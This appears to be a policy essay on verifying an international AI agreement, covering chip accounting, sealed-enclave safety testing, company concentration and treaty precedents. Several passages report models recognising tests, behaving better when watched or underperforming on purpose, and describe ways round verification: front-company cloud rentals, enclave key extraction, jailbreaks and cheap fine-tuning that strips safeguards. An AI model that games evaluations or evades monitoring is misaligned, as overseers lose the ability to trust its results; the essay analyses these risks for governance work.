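*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even a classified programme has probably bought its chips through ordinary channels at some stage, so old company records may reveal a military buyer. This holds for purchases made before an agreement, but once a state knows that inspectors will read the records, it can supply its secret programme directly from a domestic factory.

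A state can also rent chips abroad instead of owning them. The chips would be registered and in a known data centre, but the cloud company might not know who its customer really was. Fifty front companies that each rented 100 chips would together control 5,000, and none of them would look unusual. To catch this, cloud companies would have to identify their customers' real owners and compare customer lists, which both the companies and their honest customers may resist. Without the host country's help, neither Washington nor Beijing could tell whether a customer had deceived the cloud company or the company had knowingly ignored the deception.

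### The sceptical case

Sceptics can cite supporters of verification. Baker and colleagues write that states will probably be able to get around all the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. In early 2025, most of the research problems they listed were receiving little or no work. They mention grants for the relevant kinds of hardware of $4.1 million in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million more in 2025. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of development before they can be used.

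The 2026 experiments only partly answer this. They show that a cheap sensor can reveal a good deal about a chip from outside, and that people are now attacking these systems as well as building them. But no published test has involved a full-sized data centre or an opponent with a state's resources.

Some ways of checking chips may be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Inspectors with cameras could start work before then.

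The six layers may also fail together. If each has an even chance of catching a violation and they work independently, at least one will catch it 98 percent of the time. But a small, loyal and closely watched team would defeat both whistleblowers and interviewers, and would make a spy's work harder. Expert hackers might similarly defeat several technical layers at once. If the three human layers always succeed or fail together, and so do the three technical ones, the combined chance falls to 75 percent. The layers differ enough that the true figure is probably between these two, but nobody has measured it.

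The most lasting difficulty is that a dangerous model needs fewer chips over time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect registers and monitors to cope with this for a while, because they deal with chips one at a time. The search for hidden sites cannot, because there are far more small sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

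A complete register would make the search less important, since few chips would be left to hide. States will have less to search for later if they set up the register while dangerous models still need large sites. If they wait, they will start with more untraced chips, and each will be more capable.

If monitoring can't settle whether a known data centre is being used properly, a crude alternative is for the owner to switch the chips off and for inspectors to confirm with a meter or camera that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten give this as one reason to think that known sites are a solvable problem. Switching the chips off would be expensive for the owner, and it doesn't help with data centres that inspectors haven't found.

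## Checking a model's safety tests without exposing the model

Accounting for a country's chips can show that a company trained a model and roughly how much compute it used, but not whether the model is dangerous. Under the weapons rule, Washington would still want to know whether the Chinese company's model, M, passed the agreed test and whether M is the model customers are using. Beijing will not hand over M's weights, and Washington will not share the test's questions about biological weapons.

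In principle, a company and a rival state can run a safety test without the company handing over its model or the rival handing over its test. The company first fixes the model's identity with a cryptographic fingerprint. The two sides then load the model and the test into a computer that neither controls alone and that outputs only the result. Afterwards, the rival checks that the model in use has the same fingerprint as the one tested. Engineers have tried each of these steps on small models.

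### Fingerprinting the model

The fingerprint is a hash, like those that chips could log during training. It changes if the file changes but does not reveal the file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method reduces even a 2-terabyte model to 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The company can therefore give Washington M's hash before the test without handing over M. If it submits a safer model for testing instead, the hashes will not match.

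A hash shows only whether two files are identical. Companies often compress a model before offering it, storing each weight less precisely so that the model costs less to run, and the compressed copy's hash is unrelated to the original's. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) have a sealed computer compress the model and sign a statement linking the two hashes. They suggest that a company could then test the compressed copy and offer customers the full model. But a weapons rule should require tests of the full model, because it may be more capable. In their trial, the full model scored 58.9 percent on a knowledge test and the compressed copy scored 51.4 percent.

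### A test that neither side controls

The test can run in a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. When the enclave starts, it hashes every layer of software it loads and signs the resulting hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how a company and an evaluator can use this signed list. Each compares it with the software they agreed on. Anyone who builds that software from its published code gets the same hashes, so both would notice a substitution. The company sends its encrypted weights and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions only after the list matches. The enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down, which destroys the keys to its memory.

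The code that runs a model may contain trade secrets too, so the evaluator cannot inspect all of it. Instead, the enclave accepts hidden code only if it is built entirely from approved basic operations, such as adding arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out.

Google DeepMind announced a working example of such a check on 27 August 2026. The research institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers. OpenMined supplied the software, so it has an interest in reporting that the method worked.

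*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier trial that involved staff from Anthropic and the British institute but no real secrets. It used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and five rows of biology questions. The process took 28 minutes. The computer ran for just over one minute, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the test. Approval would presumably take much longer between Washington and Beijing.

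Sealed testing has also become cheaper. Schnabl and colleagues used ordinary processors, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 12 cents on an AI chip without an enclave. Nvidia's H100 chip has its own enclave, and Trask and colleagues report that using it adds less than 5 percent to the computing needed. Their model ran on a single H100, but frontier models are too large for one enclave, as Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, and joining many enclaves creates more places for information to leak.

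A harder problem for rival states is that the method requires them to trust the chip maker and the company operating the machine not to conspire with each other. In the August trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators depended on the chip makers to keep Google from reading their questions. Rival states would have the same reasons to distrust each other's enclaves as each other's chip logs, and a government could also pressure the cloud company.

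The two countries could run the test twice, once on each one's hardware. This would make the result more believable, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that it would also make the secrets less safe. Suppose each system has a 10 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the other. Faking both results would require compromising both systems, which has a 1 percent chance. A thief would need to compromise only one, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 19 percent.

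Software mistakes add to the risk. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 issues in a commercial system of this kind, eight of them severe. In one, the system loaded some settings after the software had been hashed, so an insider could have changed what the software did without changing its hash. Auditors can find such errors and engineers can fix them, but physical attacks are more worrying because the host has the machine. TEE.fail, an academic study from October 2025, showed that somebody with physical access could extract signing keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing under $1,000. A host with such a key could forge the signed list.

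As an alternative, Baker and colleagues suggest using the small cluster, guarded by both sides, that they also propose for re-running training. An enclave inside that cluster would add a second barrier. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that hardware is hard to audit, since nobody can rebuild a chip from published code and compare the two. She hopes commercial demand will lead to better enclaves, because Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use them to promote the privacy of their products. That should help, although a company protecting its customers from a curious employee needs much less security than a state protecting model weights from another state.

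A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust a chip. It can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights, but Gloria Z reports that it slows the model by several orders of magnitude. If the factor is a thousand, an answer that normally takes one second takes about 17 minutes. This slowdown rules out a full test of a large model but might allow spot checks.

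### What comes out of the room

Baker and colleagues suggest releasing only a "pass" or "fail" verdict. Each verdict is one bit of information, and a 2-terabyte model contains about 16 trillion bits, so no realistic number of verdicts would let a rival reconstruct the weights. The approved software would also let the evaluator question the model without reading its individual weights.

A pass-or-fail verdict can still reveal how capable the model is. If an evaluator is allowed to change the limit and repeat the test, they can halve the range of possible scores with each run and find a score between 0 and 100 to within a point in seven runs. The parties should therefore fix the limit and the number of runs in advance, especially if they worry that scores would show how close the race is.

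But a bare "fail" does not help the company fix the model or contest the result. The parties could keep an encrypted record of the session that opens only with a key from each of them. A company that disputed a verdict could then ask for a joint review, although this would expose the test questions to some of the company's staff.

Those questions are themselves sensitive, because a good weapons test shows what its writers know and which steps they consider hardest. Bucknall and colleagues add that a numerical test gives anyone trying to build a dangerous model a way to measure progress. Much of the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so a private company may be unable to write a test for them. Since 2024, the US agency that maintains American nuclear warheads has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks.

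An enclave can keep such questions from the company, but it cannot run the trial that the weapons rule requires, in which people without specialist training attempt planning tasks. Those people would read the tasks and the model's answers, and some might remember them. The two governments could instead run the trial with several open-weight models, give the same models an automated test, and check how well the test scores predict the trial results. If the scores predict the results well, M could take the automated test in the sealed room. The prediction might fail if M is much stronger than any of the open-weight models.

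### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A model's test results are useful only if the company sells the model that was tested. In the last step of Schnabl and colleagues' design, the public service also runs inside enclaves, which load a model only if its hash matches that of the tested model. Each answer comes with a signed record that connects it to the model and its test result, so a foreign official could check the service as an ordinary customer. Parts of this design are already on sale. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft offers a service with a public list of the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions.

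A cheaper but weaker check needs no special hardware in the public service. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven of the services gave measurably different answers. For a secret model, the verifier could record answers from the public service and compare them with M's inside the sealed room, releasing only "match" or "no match". The check would easily miss a small change, and a harmless change, such as compression, could produce "no match".

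Neither method covers a model that the company never offers to the public. If an army runs M without its safeguards, no foreign customer will receive an answer to compare. Only the accounting for chips could reveal that use, and even this might fail if the army needs few chips.

### Four kinds of access

Sealed hardware is the newest way to let an outsider judge a model, and the others can provide evidence that it cannot.

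| Form of access | What outsiders learn about weights and methods | Who can see the test questions | What a rival government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own report | Only what the company publishes | The company | A claim by the party being judged |
| Tests by the host country's institute | Behaviour before release, and often details of safeguards | The institute, and the company if the test runs on its servers | The host government's word |
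| An embedded evaluator | Training methods, internal results and research plans | The evaluator, and probably some company staff | Well-informed testimony, from somebody the rival did not choose |
| A rival's test on sealed hardware | The result only, if the hardware is secure | The rival only, if the hardware is secure | A result it can check itself |

A company's own safety report is weak evidence because the company can choose which results to include. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which one frontier developer tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and published the best score. A company could likewise test many versions for safety and report only the mildest results. Trask and colleagues also cite evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of 31 models, so a good score may partly reflect memorization.

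A national institute can look for problems the company missed. CyberScoop reported that American and British government researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities in models that OpenAI and Anthropic had given them. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from release, Britain's institute was the only body outside the United States with access to judge its safety, according to CEPA, and it published an evaluation within a week. That evaluation depended on an invitation from the company and on an alliance between the two governments.

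An embedded evaluator sees the most, including models the company has not submitted to anyone, so a company would not accept an evaluator from a rival state. Several American companies have discussed admitting evaluators of their own choosing. Embedded evaluation could be combined with testing on sealed hardware. An evaluator from the host country could confirm that M is the strongest version and record its hash, and the rival could then test the model with that hash on the sealed hardware. The rival would have to take the evaluator's word only for which version was strongest, because it would have run the test itself.

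A rival state can test open-weight models without being granted access. In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Under a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of them complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Beijing can't run the same test on the full weights of closed American models, so it would have to bargain for comparable evidence.

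### What joint testing has achieved

National institutes have tested models together three times through their international network, always with friendly governments.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, a test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called a proof of concept. It covered academic knowledge, several languages and the model's tendency to add false claims when answering from a supplied text.

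Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second joint test, presented in Paris in February 2025. The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around refusals. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm, and an AI model's grades for the answers did not always match human reviewers' judgments. Chinese and American evaluators who tested mainly in their own languages could therefore honestly reach different verdicts on the same model.

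The third exercise, from July 2025, tested AI agents, which can plan and use tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The institutes focused on how to run such tests and did not try to rank the models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says that the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

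No Chinese body is listed as a participant in any of the three exercises, and no American body is listed in the second or third. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the same network, lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea alongside the three leaders. The exercises have shown that institutes can agree on prompts, translate them and compare results, which a treaty would also require, but none included a weapons test.

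### What the tests can measure

Running a weak safety test in a secure environment does not make it stronger. Results depend on how the testers run the model. The small model in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype scored 51.4 percent compressed and 58.9 percent uncompressed, but it reached 66.7 percent in Meta's test, which included five worked examples before each question. Results also vary by chance. Three runs of the compressed model on 500 prompts, on different machines, gave 48.6, 51.4 and 52.6 percent, and the researchers attribute the gaps mainly to randomness in how the model picks words. With a limit of 50 percent, the same model would have fallen below it in one run and above it in the other two.

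For a weapons rule, the relevant score is the highest a capable misuser could get, so the agreement has to specify how hard the testers must try. It should at least name the tools, the number of attempts and the time allowed. Each government will hesitate to contribute its best techniques, because they also improve models.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists scored 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent. A rule that a model must stay below expert level would have been useful while models were below it. Once models pass that level, the test no longer shows how far above it they are, and the parties need to agree on a new test. MIRI suggests that evaluators might be able to catch up if an agreement slowed frontier development.

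A third difficulty is that models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and had models rate how likely each was to be a test. When a test and a real case are paired at random, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher rating about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for the human comparison group. Those models were asked directly, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned without being asked that it might be in a test in about 13 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's automated safety tests in September 2025.

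The problem had become more serious by February 2026. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, the outside evaluator Apollo Research saw no gross misbehaviour in preliminary testing, but the model commented on being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further work. These figures come from different settings and do not form a trend. They also count only the awareness of testing that a model writes down, so the true rates may be higher.

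Sealed hardware hides the test questions from the company but not from the model. A model that behaves better when it detects a test, or underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities, may pass honestly administered tests and still be dangerous. This threatens tests of behaviour more than tests of knowledge. Using real conversations as test material would partly address the problem, because they are harder to distinguish from normal use. An enclave could process users' conversations without showing them to a foreign evaluator.

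### After release

Companies change their models often, and every change to the weights produces a new hash. The size of an update is a poor guide to its effect, so a treaty that excused small updates could miss some that weaken a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, removed most of its safeguards. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened them somewhat.

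The alternative is to run a short automated test on every version and the full test only when the score changes. If a company updates M every two weeks and each short test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 74 percent. The parties would need a routine way to retest before anyone treated an alarm as a breach.

Added tools are harder to deal with, because they leave the weights and their hash unchanged. A model that could only write text in March may be able to search the web and run laboratory software in June. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) found that most such improvements it studied raised test scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. The fingerprint can cover the company's own tools and standing instructions, as Microsoft's list partly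 does, but not tools that customers connect. The original test therefore has to allow for tools the model is likely to get.

If the company publishes M's weights, anyone can make an altered copy with a new hash, so the fingerprint identifies only exact copies. Nobody can recall published weights, so a failed test after publication is useful only as evidence about the next model. For closed models, MIRI thinks monitoring every copy may be possible if companies keep the weights secure in a few data centres.

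### Safety cases instead of pass marks

A government could ask for a safety case instead of a test score. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe for a particular use. Regulators already require them for oil platforms and other systems. A safety case can combine evidence that no single test covers. For example, a company might concede that M knows a good deal about pathogens, but argue that its filters block such answers, that its staff watch for misuse, and that thieves could not get the weights.

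Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind make part of such a case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They argue that a model which fails their 16 tests of its ability to evade oversight and understand its own circumstances almost certainly could not do severe harm by secretly working against its developers. The argument is unusually clear, and a reader can see which test result would overturn it. But it rests on what the model cannot do, so it would not apply to a later model that passes the tests.

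Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, largely because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. A company that wants to release a model has an even stronger reason to assume from the start that the model is safe.

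Between rivals, a full safety case has two further drawbacks. It describes the safeguards and their weak points, which reveals more than a sealed test would. Judging it also takes discretion, so Washington could reject a sound Chinese case for political reasons, and Beijing could not prove that politics was the reason. A pass mark is cruder, but both sides can see whether a model met it.

Each government could judge its own companies' safety cases and let its rival check the pass mark. It could also send the rival a hash of each safety case on the day it approved the model's release. The hash would not reveal the case's contents. If the model later caused an accident and the government agreed to disclose the safety case, the rival could use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten the case since the approval.

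## How the concentration of AI development in a few firms changes the task

Companies own most AI chips, hold the model weights and run most of the safety tests, so nearly every check other than satellite monitoring and spying needs their help. Because only a few companies develop frontier AI, the two governments have few to persuade, but each is hard to replace and knows more about its models than any official does.

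### How concentrated the industry is

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025, as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent interval | Whose chips it mostly uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud companies' |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company's |
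| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud companies' |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent company's |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its parent company's |

No single developer dominates. The formula that gave 1.7 AI powers gives 4.5 developers. An agreement covering only the two largest would leave out 46 percent of the compute the five developers use.

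The companies that own the chips are a slightly different group from the leading developers. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, mostly on chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* These owners serve many customers besides the leading developers. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects the leading developers' share of compute to grow, perhaps a great deal within a few years.

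The chip supply chain is even more concentrated. It depends on TSMC for manufacturing, ASML for lithography, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI reports that half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers.

China has at least as many serious developers, but they are much smaller. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides them into large technology companies (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. It reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. It also puts American computing power at about 16 times China's, a wider gap than the five-to-one ratio in the supercomputer data. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch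 AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

A rule that applied only to the world's most capable AI models might not cover any Chinese company. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Washington would refuse a rule that bound only American companies. To cover China's best models reliably, the rule would have to include any model as capable as the American frontier was 14 months earlier.

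### Where fewer companies help

If the five largest owners opened their purchase records to a verifier, those records would account for 71 percent of the world's AI compute. That is a good start, but a country has to account for 95 percent or more. Most of the work would be tracing the other 29 percent, which many smaller owners hold.

When OpenAI trains a model in a Microsoft or Oracle data centre, a verifier can check OpenAI's declarations against the cloud company's own bills and power records. Google and Meta keep both sets of records themselves, so a verifier learns less by comparing them. SpaceX has also started renting chips to Anthropic and Google, so a verifier who knows who owns a data centre must still find out who is currently using it.

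Concentration also reduces the number of people who have to agree. The leaders of all five developers in the table, or of their parent companies, signed the White House accord of 29 September. By comparison, inspectors enforcing the chemical weapons ban have to deal with several thousand industrial plants.

Nearly all the important suppliers are in the United States or in countries allied with it. Their records help Washington count China's imported chips, but Beijing can't use them to count American chips unless Washington shares them. If it did, Beijing would get a fairly complete count with little effort, and might offer inspections of its own chip factories in return.

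### What companies can keep from governments

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. A verifier needs this information to check whether a data centre's declared jobs account for what its chips did. The company says it is giving evaluators access partly to narrow the gap between what outsiders and its own staff understand about its systems.

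A lack of money keeps regulators far behind AI companies in understanding frontier models. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than 3,000 times the annual budget of the US government's AI testing centre. A regulator with so little money depends on companies to explain their own models, and may not know which questions to ask.

Concentration also makes the threat of punishment less credible. If the US government shut down OpenAI's training and services after a violation, it would idle more than a quarter of the compute in the table, and officials who fear losing a race to China would hesitate. A government could more easily close one of fifty equal developers, because that would idle only 2 percent of the total.

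Companies also try to shape the rules. California's governor vetoed a strict frontier AI bill in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and signed the milder transparency law a year later. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict AI regulation. A company that dislikes an international rule can lobby against the treaty and then against the law that implements it.

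### Each government's hold over its companies

A treaty binds states, so it affects a company only when the company's government passes a law, attaches a condition to a licence or writes a clause into a contract to implement it.

The Chinese government can do this faster. Its regulators can already inspect public AI services, the Communist Party has committees inside large companies, and state investors hold small stakes with special rights in units of ByteDance and Alibaba. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a huge payments company, two days before trading was due to start.

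American officials can put pressure on AI companies through export licences, government contracts and investigations. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, mentions a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into the industry. But a company can challenge this pressure in court. Inspectors generally need a warrant to enter business premises if the owner refuses. In a 1984 case brought by the chemical company Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it breaks a promise to keep them confidential.

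Beijing's stronger hold over its companies will probably make the evidence it collects from them less credible. If a company has to hand over its logs when officials ask, American officials will suspect that it would also obey an order to falsify them. Washington will probably have more trouble collecting evidence from American companies, but a false official declaration would be harder to sustain there because a company can contradict the government in court and its employees can talk to newspapers.

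### Industry and the chemical and biological weapons treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened private companies to foreign inspectors, and a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would have done the same. American chemical companies supported the chemical convention, while American drug companies opposed important parts of the biological protocol. Both texts provided for an international inspectorate, which rival states do not have for AI, but AI companies would have much the same reasons to support or oppose inspections.

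The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires states to declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts, and to let inspectors in. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made more than 90 percent of America's basic industrial chemicals, had worked with the negotiators since the 1980s. Governments and companies held trial inspections at working plants to see what an inspector would learn. The final text exempts small users and holds inspectors to strict confidentiality. Under a procedure called managed access, it also lets a host cover equipment or close off a room if the host makes a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

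The companies also stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out of the treaty, which restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. The association estimated that American producers could lose up to $600 million a year in sales.

Industry support was only one reason the Senate approved the treaty. The association was already campaigning for it in September 1996, when the Clinton administration withdrew the treaty from a Senate vote it expected to lose. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, after months of bargaining that produced 28 conditions and won over the Republican leader, Trent Lott. The United States was also giving up little, because it had decided in the 1980s to destroy most of its own chemical weapons. The association probably helped most by answering the claim that inspections would ruin American business, which senators would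 otherwise have found hard to ignore.

American companies then went uninspected for three years. The treaty took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law that applied it to companies until October 1998, and the companies did not file their declarations until 2000. Meanwhile, inspectors were visiting commercial plants in other countries. The American law also lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security and bars chemical samples from leaving the country. If an AI agreement were delayed as long, companies could develop several generations of models before inspections began.

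Negotiators began work on a protocol to add similar checks to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. Their 2001 draft provided for declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that changes to the text could not fix it. He argued that it would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

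American drug companies had opposed routine visits to plants not suspected of violations. The most valuable thing in such a plant may be a strain of microbe, which a thief can copy from a few cells. The companies had got involved later than the chemical producers and would have gained little from the protocol.

Their opposition gave the new Bush administration a respectable additional argument, but it would probably have made the same decision anyway, for reasons of its own. Drug companies in Europe and Japan shared many of the same worries, yet their governments wanted the negotiations to continue. The administration was sceptical of arms control treaties in general, and it had secrets to protect. The New York Times reported that September that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, one of which built a small germ plant from commercially available parts.

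AI companies resemble both industries. A data centre is like a chemical plant, a large site where inspectors can count things without learning much, and companies might accept such checks if they helped to design them. Model weights are like the strain of microbe, because a thief who gets a copy has everything. Companies will probably resist any inspection near the weights until sealed tests have been shown to work on large models. Negotiators could also copy the chemical treaty's trade rule, for example by allowing the sale of advanced chips only to companies that accept the checks. That would give companies in both countries a commercial reason to want the agreement.

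### What companies offered in 2026

American companies and their staff made several offers in 2026 that could support an international agreement. The table compares them with what Chinese companies have done.

| Commitment | What an outsider, including a rival state, can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | The names and employers of most signatories | Whether any company will act on it |
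| White House accord, September 2026 | Whether each company announces an auditor and a process by the deadlines | The auditor's rigour, and anything it doesn't publish |
| METR's access to Anthropic, October 2026 | METR's reports, and any public dispute over a redaction | That METR saw everything relevant |
| OpenAI's agreements with assessors, November 2026 | Who the assessors are and what they publish | That their access was wide enough to find problems |
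| Safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies, December 2024 | Any test results the companies choose to publish | Whether the tests and safety teams exist as described |
| Open-weight releases by Chinese companies | The behaviour of the published model | What happened before release, and any unpublished models |

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had the most support among people who build the models. A copy made on 28 July lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that Anthropic endorsed it as a company. The signatories ask the government to act, and the letter commits no employer to anything, so Beijing would have nothing to verify. The letter may still be useful evidence that people with inside knowledge would support a check,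 and some of them might one day report a breach.

Dario Amodei made a firmer offer on 12 September, when he committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. The terms became public in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

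Customer data, privileged legal documents and the model's architecture remain off limits. The architecture matters for an international agreement because nobody can confirm a training run by repeating part of it without knowing how the model is built. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity group reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

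The companies also choose their own reviewers. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders published, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Accenture, a consulting company, is another of Anthropic's evaluators, and Anthropic will pay for its work directly. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has significant other business with a developer should evaluate it.

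Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on the same day in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman pledged. The agreements may satisfy the White House accord, which OpenAI cited, because its terms are less demanding. Outsiders could notice the shortfall only because the September pledge was specific, so a treaty should be at least as specific.

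Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the voluntary accord's four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could both comply while testing for different dangers. The signatories promised to meet and set common standards. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they also accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

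The auditors' reports would be the accord's most useful product for a rival, if Washington agreed to share parts of them. Beijing could, for example, ask each auditor to confirm in writing that it had seen a list of every model trained above an agreed size. To give Beijing a false answer, a private auditor would then have to lie as well as the US government, although Beijing would have had no say in choosing the auditor.

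In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments arranged by a national industry association. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for serious risks and be more open about what the models can do. Neither these commitments nor the White House accord gives an outside judge power over the signatories, but the accord does require an external auditor. Zhipu AI is missing from METR's list of companies with published safety frameworks, despite its promise at the Seoul summit.

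Chinese companies nevertheless offer evidence that the leading American companies mostly withhold. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese developers publish their models' weights and code, and by March 2026 other people had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. American officials can test those weights without asking anyone. But companies publish weights for commercial reasons and can stop, and Alibaba has recently moved towards closed releases.

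### How long the concentration will last

Concentration helps verification only while dangerous abilities remain with a few developers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months and an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

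The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have less chance to train on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. At that rate, a four-month lag on public benchmarks would actually be nearly eight months. The paper's data are imperfect, but the public and private benchmarks showed a similar trend.

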